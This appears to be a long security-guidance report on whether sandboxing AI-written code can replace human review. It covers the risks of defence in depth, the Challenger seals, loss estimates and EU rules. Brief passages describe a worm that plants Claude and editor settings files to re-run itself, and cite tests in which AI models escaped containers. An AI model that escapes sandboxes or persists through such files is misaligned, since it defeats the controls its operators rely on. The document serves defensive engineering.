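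Laptops are harder to protect because developers need credentials to do their work. A sandbox around the coding agent covers only part of the machine, and Cohen and colleagues showed how programs outside it can act on files the agent writes inside it. ChainDrop also exploited the way programs act on project files. It could add settings files for Claude and Visual Studio Code, a popular code editor, to a project, so that using either tool there later could restart the worm. Deleting the infected package would not have removed those files.

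Waiting before installing new versions is another easy protection. The package manager pnpm now has a 24-hour minimum age for releases, and npm offers a similar setting. This works well against attacks that people notice quickly. It would have done little against indexed-btree, which researchers reported in September after it had been on npm since June. Waiting also delays security fixes, which can raise the chance of a sandbox escape through a known flaw. The team should allow exceptions for urgent fixes once someone has looked at them.

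### What provenance records add

A provenance record is a signed statement of which source code and which build process produced a package. The best-known standard for these records is SLSA, which is meant to give "confidence that the code you run is the code you analyzed", according to its introduction. Nobody has read the converter's code, so a provenance record would only give confidence that production runs that same unread code.

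The records are still useful. Microsoft found that many ChainDrop releases had no matching change in the project's public source, because the worm had modified the finished packages and published them directly. A company that accepted only packages with valid records might have blocked many of those releases. The records also help investigators trace a bad release to the change that caused it.

Provenance records offer much less protection when an attacker gets into the source or the build. The malicious TanStack packages carried valid records because TanStack's own process had built them, and Unit 42 calls this the first documented case of a worm producing packages with valid records. The AsyncAPI packages had valid records too. In September 2026 an attacker used a stolen account to add malware to a small package for AI tools, and the package's usual build process published the malicious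 version with a valid record. Mascellino (2026), in *Attackers Abuse npm Trusted Publishing in GHAPPIER Campaign*, cites the security company CloudSEK's point that provenance shows where a package was built, not whether its source can be trusted.

Rules about who may change the source close some of this gap. An early version of SLSA treated a change as intended if two authorised people had approved it, which would make a single stolen account less useful to an attacker. But two people can still approve a decimal-comma error, particularly if neither reads the code, so a converter that gets every European invoice wrong could have a perfect provenance record.

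### Reuse in another product

Code can leave its sandbox permanently when someone reuses it. Suppose the approver accepts the converter without reading its code because it handles only public brochures and runs in a container with no network access. A year later, a developer working on the invoice service needs to read tables from spreadsheets. The converter already does this and has run without trouble, so the developer copies that part of its code. The copied code now runs in a program that holds the supplier database's password, and its output determines how much people get paid.

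Nobody has broken a rule or escaped a sandbox. The original decision was reasonable, but it depended on the container and the brochures, and the developer copied only the code. The developer may not know that nobody read it, since a year in production looks like evidence of quality, even if the code handled no hostile files or European invoices in that time.

A coding agent could even do the copying without anyone deciding on it.

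Chromium avoids much of this problem by holding even its sandboxed Rust code to the standard for privileged processes. This takes more work at the start, but developers can later move the code into a privileged process without checking why reviewers accepted it.

If the converter's team wants to avoid that work, it should make the code harder to reuse by accident. It could offer the converter only as a service that other programs call, so that they get its output while its code stays in the container. The invoice service would still have to check the amounts it gets back. The team should also put a notice at the top of the source files, where people and agents will see it, saying that nobody has reviewed the code and naming the sandbox and the data for which the company accepted it.

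## Recognise the misuse of defence in depth

When an approver points out gaps like these, the converter's team may answer that no single safeguard has to be perfect because the company has several. This appeals to defence in depth, the practice of using several protective layers so that the failure of one does not cause the loss. The practice is sound. Engineers add layers because they expect each one to fail sometimes, and they maintain each as though the others might already have failed. The team misuses the practice if it treats one layer as a reason to let another weaken, because the company then has less protection from the same number of layers.

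### Why faults build up behind several layers

People can drive through Paris in the rush hour because they see their mistakes at once and correct them. Rasmussen, in *Critical Issues in Industrial Risk Management*, contrasts this with work on a system that has several layers of defence, where a mistake that disables one layer usually has no visible effect and so can persist for months. If a developer loosens the converter's network policy to investigate a problem and forgets to restore it, the converter will keep producing PDFs as usual.

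Rasmussen, who studied industrial risk at Denmark's Risø National Laboratory, expected more benefit from finding hidden faults sooner than from making them rarer. Suppose a hidden fault disables each of two layers once a year, at unrelated times, for six months. Both layers are then down at the same time for an average of three months a year. If a daily test finds each fault within a day, that overlap falls to about four minutes a year. Making faults 180 times rarer would help about as much, but few teams could manage that.

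Reason (1990), in *The contribution of latent human failures to the breakdown of complex systems*, called these hidden faults latent failures. They do no damage until they combine with something else, such as an operator's slip or unusual weather. Reason considered layered defences an enormous engineering achievement, because many dangerous systems can now survive any single failure. But the layers also make a system harder for the people who run it to understand, so faults accumulate unnoticed. He cited an analysis of 180 significant events at nuclear plants in 1983 and 1984, in which operators were responsible for only about 8% of the root causes. Most came from maintenance work or managers' decisions.

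Reason also described how managers defend a bad safety record by blaming careless operators and citing the safety devices and procedures they have put in place as evidence. He found the reaction understandable but thought it kept managers from discovering what was wrong. A team that answers a question about its container by listing its other safeguards may be doing the same thing.

Layers can weaken gradually without anyone deciding to weaken them, as Rasmussen (1997) explains in *Risk management in a dynamic society*. Managers want lower costs and staff want easier ways to work, so both try small shortcuts. A shortcut that breaches one layer causes no trouble while the others hold, so people keep using it. Whether it is safe depends on what other departments have done to their layers, which people in one department can't easily see. Rasmussen concluded that layered defences are likely to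 decay wherever pressure to cut costs dominates. Before the Zeebrugge ferry disaster of 1987, people responsible for cargo, passenger numbers, schedules and docking had each made decisions that helped their own part of the business. Together, those decisions made it possible for the ship to capsize.

Reason's theory became famous as the Swiss cheese model, a drawing published in 2000. Each slice is a defence, and an accident happens when the holes line up. Larouzee and Le Coze review the objections to the model in *Good and bad reasons*. Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher, argues that it assumes the defences are independent. Erik Hollnagel argues that it treats an accident as the end of a line of causes, when causes and effects in real systems influence each other. Other critics say it gives no guidance on what counts as a hole or how to find one. Reason had doubts too, and wrote in 1997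 that investigators might have gone too far in looking for causes remote from the accident. Larouzee and Le Coze still defend the model, partly because it helped move attention from individual workers to the whole organisation.

Rasmussen's account also has critics. *Rasmussen and practical drift* cites Sidney Dekker's point that departures from procedure may be as common before safe outcomes as before accidents. Hollnagel adds that such departures are normally how people learn to handle uncertainty. An approver therefore can't conclude that a layer has decayed just because a team no longer follows the written procedure. Although the theories can't replace testing, they are a good reason to test each layer separately.

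### The Challenger joint seals

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart soon after launch on 28 January 1986, killing its crew of seven. The presidential Rogers Commission traced the accident to a joint in the right booster rocket, where the seals failed to hold back hot gas. Each of these joints had two rubber O-rings, and the secondary ring was meant to seal the joint if the primary ring failed.

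Thiokol, the company that made the boosters, had based the design on the Titan rocket, whose joints had one O-ring. Adding a second, backup ring required a longer joint, which bent more easily under pressure. In a 1977 test, engineers found that pressure inside the rocket pushed the joint's metal surfaces apart, when they had expected it to press them together. This movement could lift the backup ring away from the surface it had to seal, so the same pressure that strained the primary ring could also disable its backup.

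The rings shared other weaknesses. Thiokol had originally planned two different kinds of seal, partly because they would respond differently when workers assembled the joint, but it switched to two of the same kind. Both were rubber, which springs back slowly in the cold. In tests in 1985, a ring at 100°F stayed in contact with the metal as the gap opened, while a ring at 50°F hadn't regained contact after ten minutes.

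Even the leak test on the seals caused damage. Technicians forced air into each joint, which could blow holes in the putty that shielded the rings from hot gas. In the first nine flights, which used lower test pressures, inspectors found only one case of ring damage in the joints between rocket segments. After NASA raised the pressure to 200 pounds per square inch, more than half of the missions had damage or leaks in those joints.

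NASA knew the backup was weak. In 1980 it classified the joint as having a backup, but noted in the same entry that nobody knew whether the secondary ring would seal once pressure passed about 40% of the expected maximum. In December 1982 NASA reclassified the joint as Criticality 1, which meant that a failure could destroy the shuttle and that there was no backup. Three months later, officials waived the rule requiring a backup. Glynn Lunney, a manager involved in the waiver, told the commission that NASA couldn't rely on the secondary ring, "but we would expect the primary O-ring to always be there".

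Officials later used the secondary ring to excuse damage to the primary. On a flight in January 1985, hot gas got past a primary ring and heated the secondary one, which had never happened before. At the top-level review before the next launch, a one-page chart listed the risk as acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy". NASA was now relying on a backup whose weakness it had earlier accepted because it expected the main seal to hold.

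That April, a primary ring in another type of joint at the rocket's nozzle failed to seal at all, and the secondary ring behind it partly eroded. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the booster project, formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each of the six flights before the accident. The commission found that both Thiokol and NASA's rocket centre kept relying on the secondary ring long after NASA had declared that the joint had no backup.

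Besides citing the backup, the officials had calculated that hot gas could erode at most 0.090 inches of a primary ring, and a laboratory test had shown that a ring would still seal with 0.095 inches missing. But that April, erosion in the nozzle joint reached 0.171 inches. Officials also claimed a "safety factor of three" for the joints between segments, because erosion on an earlier flight had been only a third as deep as the cut that made a ring fail in an experiment.

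Feynman, a physicist on the commission, rejected that use of the term in *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared the joint to a bridge built to carry extra weight. If a beam cracks a third of the way through under the expected load, the bridge doesn't have a safety factor of three, because its design has failed even though it is still standing. The O-rings were not supposed to erode at all, so any erosion was a warning that engineers didn't understand the joint. Feynman likened relying on earlier successful flights to taking comfort from surviving the first shot in Russian roulette.

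The earlier flights contained useful evidence, but managers left out most of it. The night before the launch, they compared temperatures only among the flights with ring damage and saw no pattern. If they had included the undamaged flights, they would have seen damage on all four flights with joints at 63°F or colder, but on only three of the 20 flights at 66°F or warmer. Challenger's joints were at about 31°F.

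### Four forms of the misuse in software

A software team is unlikely to say that it is letting one layer weaken because another is in place. An approver is more likely to see the misuse in one of the following forms.

Each team may rely on another team's layer. For example, the converter's developers might skip review because the platform team provides a container, while the platform team keeps using an ordinary container because it assumes the developers review their code. The monitoring team might then ignore the converter's alerts because it believes the code has been both reviewed and contained. Each decision sounds reasonable by itself, but nobody has checked anything. An approver can expose this by asking each team for evidence that its own layer works, without reference to any other team's.

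Teams may also lower a flaw's severity rating because the code is "sandboxed". Suppose a tester finds a way to use a malformed invoice to change a supplier's bank details in the company's invoice service. The team lowers the rating from critical to low because the service runs in a sandbox. But the service has permission to change those details, so the sandbox does not limit the harm. A lower rating would make sense for a flaw in a copy of the converter that can read only one document and has no network access.

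A team might sensibly give a flaw in a component a lower rating because the component runs in a container. The platform team might also give a flaw in the container a low rating because an attacker would first have to take over a component. Nobody would then hurry to fix either flaw, although an attacker could use them together to reach the host. The approver should ask which part of the harm requires escaping the container, and how quickly the organisation fixes flaws that would allow an escape.

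A company can mistake a long period without incidents for proof that a layer works or is no longer needed. Feynman reports that shuttle managers had suggested cutting back the elaborate tests of the flight software because the tests seemed unnecessary so late in the programme. He objected that even a small change to one part of a program can cause errors in another, and NASA kept changing the software for new payloads. The software's good record was also probably due in part to those tests.

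A lack of incidents is especially weak evidence that a layer works when attacks are rare. If an attacker exploits the converter once every ten years on average, a given year has about a 90% chance of passing without an attack, even if the container would stop nothing. If a layer could have stopped working a year ago without the team noticing, the team needs to test it.

Finally, a team may treat a limit on one kind of harm as a limit on every kind. Kenton Varda's claim that no security bug in a gadget's code matters is a documented example, because a gadget that can't send data out can still lose or alter it. The shuttle's designers avoided a similar mistake. They installed four identical main computers so that a flight could survive the breakdown of one, but all four ran the same program. A programming error could have affected them all, and NASA tested the software very carefully. The converter's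 team can ask which harms a layer leaves unchanged, which for a container include every wrong number in an invoice.

### Whether protection makes people careless

Some people oppose extra layers of defence because they think anyone who feels protected will take more risks, which researchers call risk compensation. If this effect were strong enough, a sandbox could make developers so careless that the company became less safe.

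Rasmussen thought people would very likely adapt to a wider safety margin by using it up, and gave radar and anti-lock brakes as examples. Scott Sagan, who studies nuclear security, argued in 2004 that adding guards could make nuclear sites less secure. One insider might defeat the whole force, guards might leave the work to each other, and managers who felt safer might take more risks. *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004) supports Sagan's argument and adds that many attempts to improve safety and security weaken a system.

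Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, accepts that these effects are possible but points out that nobody had published data on their size, which strongly affects the result. In Sagan's example, one guard is 75% effective and each additional guard lowers everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points, so a force of six is useless. If each additional guard instead lowers the others' effectiveness by only 5% of its current value, protection soon rises to nearly 100% and stays there well beyond six guards. Bunn considers a proportional reduction more plausible because many sites employ large numbers of guards.

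More protection could also make people try harder. Some guards at American nuclear plants said they would probably run from an attack because they would be hopelessly outgunned. Bunn expects they would be much more likely to fight if the force were large enough to win. Developers might similarly take more care over a sandbox's settings if they believed the sandbox could stop an attacker, though nobody seems to have tested this.

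Ghaffarzadegan (2008), in *How a System Backfires*, simulated a generic security system and found support for two of Sagan's three concerns. Shared failures could make extra guards counterproductive, and shirking made the system less efficient. The third, overcompensation, which is closest to risk compensation, didn't make the system backfire. A simulation depends on its assumptions, so this is only weak evidence about real guards and even weaker evidence about programmers.

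The shuttle programme suggests that extra layers of protection can make people careless but don't have to, at least if people understand what the layers can't do. Managers accepted damaged seals partly because the joint had a backup seal. The software developers worked on a system with four main computers and a fifth in reserve, but Feynman found no sign that their standards were falling. A separate group, acting as the customer, looked for faults in each release. It had found unexpected errors only about six times, and the developers treated each one as very serious.

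An approver shouldn't assume that the container has or hasn't made the converter's team careless. Bunn recommends using mock attacks to settle this question for guards. A company could test reviewers in a similar way by planting the same kinds of flaw in components they believe are sandboxed and in others they don't, then comparing how many they report. In any case, the converter's team has openly asked to skip review rather than becoming careless without realising it, so the approver can weigh the request's benefits and drawbacks.

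### When moving effort is right

Organisations can't always keep every layer at full strength because, as Reason points out, they all have limited money, equipment, people and time. If a review takes many hours and finds little, the team may do more good by spending those hours on a sandbox. The aviation and payment-card rules allow that kind of trade under strict conditions.

The loss formula can show whether a trade makes sense. In the earlier cost example, H_in is $20,000, H_out is $1 million, and attacks occur once every ten years without review and half as often with it. Suppose the chance of escape is 30% for the current container and 3% for a hardened microVM, and that moving to the microVM costs no more than the review.

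| Choice | Expected yearly loss from attacks |
|---|---|
| Keep the review and the present container | $16,000 |
| Drop the review and change nothing else | $32,000 |
| Drop the review and move to the microVM | $5,000 |

On these figures, the team would be right to spend its money on the microVM. Adding the review would lower the expected loss by only another $2,500 a year. But the team is asking to drop the review and change nothing else, which would double the expected loss. An approver should ask where the saved hours will go. If the team can't say which layer will get them and who will do the work, it is cutting protection.

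A safeguard that replaces part of a review also has to protect against the same harm. Moving to a microVM won't catch wrong invoice amounts, so some of the time saved on review should go into checking the PDFs.

The team could also take on less work instead of reviewing it less carefully. Feynman thought NASA should save money by accepting fewer requests for software changes, not by testing each change less. If hardly any customers upload an old spreadsheet format, the converter's team could stop supporting it. They would then have less code to review and fewer kinds of hostile file to worry about.

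Another argument in the team's favour comes from Rasmussen, who thought that working close to a known limit could be safer than requiring a large margin that decays unpredictably under pressure. If the company's reviewers approve changes by reflex, other teams may be relying on a check that hardly exists. Openly recording that nobody reads the converter's code could then be safer than keeping a nominal review, because the platform team would know that its sandbox has to work without the support of review.

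## Choose the level of review and say when to reopen the choice

After these checks, an approver has a rough value for most parts of the loss formula. H_in comes from the list of privileges, e from the boundary's settings and record, and r from testing the company's own reviewers. The value of f is harder to estimate, but records of attacks on similar components give a starting point. The approver can then decide which parts of review the team may drop, and what would make that decision out of date.

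### The formula with numbers

Review is worth r × f × (H_in + e × H_out) a year. Suppose, for illustration, that attackers exploit a flaw in the component once every five years on average (f = 0.2), that review would halve that rate (r = 0.5), and that an escape would cost the company a further $2 million (H_out).

| Component | H_in | e | Yearly value of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scratch dashboard | $1,000 | 1% | $2,100 |
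| The same dashboard with customer records | $500,000 | 1% | $52,000 |
| Scratch dashboard in a weaker sandbox | $1,000 | 20% | $40,100 |
| Dashboard with customer records in a weaker sandbox | $500,000 | 20% | $90,000 |

The first two dashboards run in the same sandbox, but review is about 25 times as valuable for the one with customer records. Even a perfect sandbox would lower the value of that review only from $52,000 to $50,000, because an attacker could take the records without escaping. A team that describes its sandbox but not its data leaves out the factor that most affects the value of review here.

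For the scratch dashboard, nearly all the value of review comes from the risk of escape, so raising e from 1% to 20% makes review 19 times as valuable. But going back to the stronger sandbox is a better response to a weak one than adding review, because it would save $76,000 a year rather than $40,100.

The company can also reduce H_out by running the scratch dashboard on a separate machine with little else of value. An escape might then cost only $50,000, and review would be worth $1,100 a year even in the weaker sandbox.

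If reviewing every release costs $6,000 a year, review of the scratch dashboard pays for itself once e is above about 3%. The earlier estimate of e for a well-run microVM was 0.5% to 9%, so switching to one doesn't settle whether review is worth the money. The approver could ask for a cheaper review, such as an AI audit whose findings a person checks, or move the dashboard to that separate machine.

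Average cost is sometimes the wrong measure. With f at 0.2 and e at 1%, an escape happens about once in 500 years and costs $2 million, which averages $4,000 a year. A company with $1 million in the bank would not survive that escape, so it should decide on the largest single loss it can accept before it looks at averages.

The formula also includes only the company's losses. If a component leaks the address of someone hiding from a violent partner, the company may pay a fine, but the worst harm falls on a person who never agreed to the risk and gains nothing from the lighter review. For harms like this, the approver should set a minimum level of review that applies however much a lighter review would save. The first edition of the medical-device standard similarly based a part's safety class on severity alone.

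### A sandboxed image decoder

Suppose a photo-sharing app uses an AI-written decoder to turn strangers' image files into pixels. The decoder runs in a process that can't open files or contact the network. Each picture gets a new process, so a malicious file can't affect the next person's picture. The process returns only the pixels, width and height.

The team may drop the line-by-line search for exploitable bugs in the decoder, because an attacker who took it over could do little more than show the wrong picture or waste processor time up to a limit.

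The team should keep its tests on pictures whose correct pixels it knows, including rotated, transparent and very large ones. It also needs the list of outside libraries, and someone should check which formats and sizes the specification allows. Automated tests with malformed files take little enough effort to keep too.

A person should spend the hours saved carefully reading the interface, the code in the app that receives the pixels. This code has to check, for example, that the amount of pixel data matches the stated width and height. Chromium also tells developers to copy certain messages out of shared memory before reading them, because a hijacked decoder could otherwise change the data after the app had checked it.

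The receiving code should also be short. The Chromium project wants any unsafe code inside a memory-safe language to be small, sit behind a safe interface and have its assumptions written down, so that a person can verify it with simple local reasoning. That is a good test for the receiving code too. If the code is too long to pass, the message format is probably too complicated.

Finally, someone has to test the sandbox's settings, and the platform team has to keep the operating system underneath up to date.

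This assumes that a wrong picture does little harm. If the app displayed medical scans, the team would need much stronger evidence that the decoder was correct, however good the sandbox was.

### A personal dashboard without credentials

Suppose a building manager asks a model for a dashboard that charts electricity use from a spreadsheet exported once a month. Only the manager opens the dashboard, which runs in a browser sandbox with no network access and holds no passwords or keys.

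Here the team may use the code without any person reading it. They don't need a formal specification either, because the manager knows what the chart should show and can ask for changes.

The manager should still compare one month's total with the electricity bill, which takes a minute and would catch a misread decimal comma. The original spreadsheet should be kept where the dashboard can't access it, so that a bug can't destroy the only copy.

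An expert has to review the platform instead, as with Kenton Varda's gadgets, but one review can cover every dashboard that runs on it. The expert should confirm that a dashboard has no credentials and can't use the manager's signed-in session.

Building the dashboard may be riskier than using it. The *Secure Coding with AI Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, warns that many developers let coding agents act without asking for approval. Such an agent has all the developer's permissions, which on the manager's office laptop would go far beyond those of the finished dashboard. The approver should therefore require the agent to work in a sandbox too.

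The decision also depends on the dashboard staying personal. If the manager starts using its totals to bill tenants, errors in the calculation will cost them money, so someone will have to check it properly.

### A payment service in a container

Suppose an online shop has an AI-written service that charges customers, issues refunds and records who has paid. The service holds a key to the shop's account with a payment company. The team has configured the service's container well and installs fixes promptly.

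Almost all the likely harm is inside the boundary. An attacker who took over the service could issue false refunds with the key. Even without an attacker, the service may retry a charge whose confirmation got lost and bill the customer twice, and the container would permit both charges. If this happened to 2,000 customers paying $60 each on a busy evening, the shop would wrongly take $120,000.

The team can therefore drop very little of its review. It can spend less time on flaws that only give access to other programs' files on the same machine, because the container limits that access. If the service is written entirely in a memory-safe language, reviewers can also spend less time on memory errors, but the reason is the language rather than the container.

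Someone who understands payments should read the code that calculates amounts, authorises refunds and handles repeated requests. The team should also keep the specification review, the tests, the static analysis and the tracing of outside libraries. An AI audit would help, but it shouldn't be the only review. If the service handles card data, the payment-card rules may require code review anyway.

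The settings, interface and platform need checking as well:

- For the settings, the approver should ask what the key permits. The payment company may be able to restrict refunds to the original card and cap the daily total.
- For the interface, the approver should find out which programs can request a charge or a refund, and how the service confirms who is asking.
- For the platform, someone has to confirm that fixes for the host's kernel arrive on time.

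The shop could also run a separate program every night to compare the payment company's records with its own orders. This check wouldn't prevent a double charge, but it would keep the mistake from continuing for weeks.

The team can still reduce its workload by splitting the service. The code for receipts and monthly reports doesn't need the key, so the team could move it to a component without key access. Reviewers might then need to read only 500 lines carefully instead of 5,000, and the approver could accept a much lighter review for the rest.

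### A written form for the decision

The decision should fit on one page, because people have to read it again whenever something changes. After a sentence naming the parts of review that the team has dropped, it needs five entries. For the image decoder, they might be:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Harm bounded | A malicious file can spoil its own picture and use two seconds of processor time. The sandbox does not limit wrong colours or rotation. |
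| Assumed privileges | Reads one picture and returns pixels, width and height. No files, network or credentials. New process for each picture. |
| Evidence for the boundary | On 1 December 2026 a test program in the decoder's place failed to open a file or make a connection. Two named engineers have read the receiving code. |
| Owner | The named head of the photo team, who can switch the decoder off |
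| Expiry date | 1 June 2027 |

The first entry should include harms the sandbox doesn't limit, since those are the easiest to forget later. The evidence should be something a person did on a particular date. The owner needs the authority to switch the component off, because that may be the only safe response to a serious flaw in the sandbox. Six months is a judgement, and an approver could reasonably choose a shorter period for a component that changes every week.

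*The new CRA guidance in practice* (2026), an article by the German security company Schutzwerk, recommends a similar record for software sold in the European Union. Each entry covers a threat, the function or interface it affects, the assumption about where the software runs, the protective measure, evidence such as a test result, and the decision on the remaining risk. A company that already keeps such a record could add the owner and expiry date to it.

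### Events that reopen the decision

The owner should reopen the decision before the expiry date if any of these things happens:

- The component gains a permission or a connector to another service.
- It starts to handle a new type of data.
- Another product reuses its code.
- Its boundary has a known flaw that nobody has patched within the agreed time.
- Attackers become much more capable.

Components tend to accumulate permissions even when nobody is careless. Developers add a permission when something breaks without it, but nobody removes an unneeded one because it causes no visible problem. In the example above, one new permission to read customer records raised the value of review from $2,100 to $52,000 a year.

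The size of a release is a poor guide to whether this has happened. Schutzwerk notes that even a small convenience feature, such as staying logged in, can expose new data or add a new interface. It recommends asking before each release which interfaces, data flows, privileges, execution environments and dependencies have changed. Software can do part of this check by comparing the component's settings with the privileges on the written form, and can block the release if they differ.

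A company can also measure how quickly its components gain permissions. It could compare the current permissions of 20 components it approved a year ago with their original ones. If eight have gained permissions without being reassessed, a one-year expiry period is too long.

An unpatched flaw in the sandbox is more urgent. Suppose someone publishes a reliable exploit for the scratch dashboard's sandbox, so that e rises from 1% to 100%. Without review, the expected loss rises from about $12 a day to about $1,100 a day, even if attacks don't become more frequent. A week's delay in fixing the flaw then costs as much as nearly two years of normal operation. The owner should install the fix or switch the dashboard off, because a code review would take too long to help.

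The time available can be very short. Bugcrowd advised patching the Copy Fail kernel flaw within 24 hours. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) expects more pressure to patch quickly, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. The NCSC advises organisations to turn on automatic updates, and to use hot patching (installing fixes on a running system) where this doesn't disrupt the service. It also warns that patching won't always be enough, because suppliers no longer issue fixes for some old technology. If the sandbox or its host loses support, the owner should treat that as an unpatched flaw.

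Some announced flaws don't put the component at risk, so the owner can ask whether the flawed code is on the host and whether the component can reach it. If the component can't reach it, the decision may stand, but someone has to verify this and add the evidence to the form.

A jump in attackers' abilities is harder to define, so the form should name a measurable trigger. A newer model had escaped at least once in every task within two months of the first results from Marchand and colleagues' container tests. A one-year decision based on those first results would have been out of date for its last ten months.

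Lower prices can have a similar effect to better models, because attackers can afford longer attempts with the same model. In the same tests, each tenfold increase in the amount of text a model could use raised its success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

The best trigger may be the performance of models that anyone can download, because no provider can block an attacker from using one. In the first round, a downloadable model from OpenAI escaped in 16% of attempts, about a third of the rate for Claude Opus 4.5. An owner could agree to reopen the decision when a downloadable model matches the best score at the time of signing. Watching this closely makes sense because the NCSC, in its assessment of the threat up to 2027, judged that the most significant AI development in cyber security would very likely be help with finding and exploiting flaws.

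### What official guidance says about AI-written code

In March 2026 the NCSC warned that AI-generated code presented "intolerable risks" for many organisations (ITPro's *NCSC warns vibe coding poses a major risk to businesses*). But its chief executive, Richard Horne, told a security conference that AI coding tools could become a net benefit for security in the longer term if the industry quickly developed safeguards for them (Infosecurity Magazine's *RSA Conference*).

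The NCSC discussed both isolation and review as safeguards. According to Computer Weekly, it asked how to build systems with fixed rules that limit what malicious or unsafe code can do, and what platforms should host AI-generated services. The Record reports that the NCSC also urged wider use of automated code review and testing. A team could cite this to support replacing some human reading with automated review, but not to justify using a container instead of review.

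The NCSC suggested that AI-written code might one day run under tighter restrictions than the most secure commercial software has ever had. That would considerably strengthen the team's case, but only for components that run under such restrictions. In separate advice on using advanced AI to find vulnerabilities, the agency said AI should complement human expertise, not replace it (Digital Watch's *UK cyber agency warns of growing vulnerability risks from Frontier AI*).

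NIST, the US federal standards agency, publishes a general framework for secure software development. Its draft revision, *SSDF Version 1.2* (2025), was open for comment until the end of January 2026. According to *SSDF 1.2 Changes Ahead*, a summary by Cycode, which sells security tools, the draft explicitly adds default and other common configurations to what developers should test. This supports checking the sandbox's settings as well as the code.

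*AI-Assisted Secure Coding*, an appendix to an OWASP standard for AI systems, calls for appropriate review and approval of AI-generated infrastructure and build settings before anyone runs them. A team that sandboxes AI-written code to avoid reviewing it would therefore still need to review the sandbox settings if AI wrote those too.

### What the Cyber Resilience Act requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), known as the Cyber Resilience Act, sets security requirements for software and connected devices sold or supplied commercially in the EU. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities, and they must send a first warning within 24 hours of learning of one. Most other duties begin on 11 December 2027.

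*EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a summary by the law firm Orrick, explains that the Act generally applies to software that users run on their own devices and not to software that they only use remotely. The Act would cover the image decoder as part of a photo app that a company supplies commercially in the EU. It would not cover the building manager's dashboard, because nobody supplies the dashboard to anyone. The payment service would probably fall outside the Act if customers used it only through the shop's website. It could fall within the Act if the shop had developed the service itself and also supplied a mobile app that needed it to take payments.

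For products it covers, the Act requires manufacturers to limit the ways an attacker can get in and to reduce the impact of an incident. A sandbox can help with both. But the Act also requires manufacturers to release products "without known exploitable vulnerabilities", to fix vulnerabilities without delay, and to carry out "effective and regular tests and reviews" of the product's security. Doing well on one requirement doesn't satisfy another, so sandboxing doesn't replace review.

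The Act doesn't require a person to read every line either. Manufacturers choose their measures based on a documented risk assessment, which isolation can affect. The Act defines an exploitable vulnerability as one that an adversary could effectively use "under practical operational conditions". The March draft of the European Commission's *Commission guidance on the application of Regulation (EU) 2024/2847 (Cyber Resilience Act)* (2026) accepts that some flaws are exploitable only in a laboratory or simulation. A sandbox might therefore make a particular memory error unexploitable in practice, but it would not do so for a flaw that let an attacker misuse the component's own permissions.

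The duty to test and review largely prevents manufacturers from exploiting the word "known" by not looking for flaws. According to Orrick, manufacturers also have to consider under the final guidance whether new threats require new tests, so repeating the same tests unchanged is not enough. The photo app's maker would therefore need to keep looking for flaws in the decoder after release, though automated tests could do much of that work.

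A manufacturer can't use the loss formula to decide whether a product complies. The European Commission said in its draft that a manufacturer's internal risk tolerance, commercial strategy and costs are irrelevant to whether a product meets the essential requirements, and Orrick reports the same position in the final version. If review costs more than its value under the formula, the manufacturer may still have to do it or change the product.

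Schutzwerk explains that a protected environment can be part of a product's intended use if it is real and documented, but a vague instruction to customers can't make up for a design flaw. The photo app's manufacturer could rely on a sandbox in its risk assessment if the app included one, but would still be responsible for the unsafe design if it merely advised customers to run the app in a container.

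How authorities will apply this is still somewhat uncertain. The Commission's guidance isn't binding, and when the final version appeared in July 2026, the EU had not yet cited any harmonised standard that manufacturers could follow to be presumed compliant (cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026)). There was therefore no approved standard for how much credit a sandbox should get.

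The Act also gives manufacturers a reason to understand their code. They generally have to handle vulnerabilities for at least five years, or for as long as people are likely to use the product if that is shorter. An AI agent may be able to write most of the fixes, but someone still has to judge whether each fix works without breaking anything else, which will be harder if nobody has read the code.
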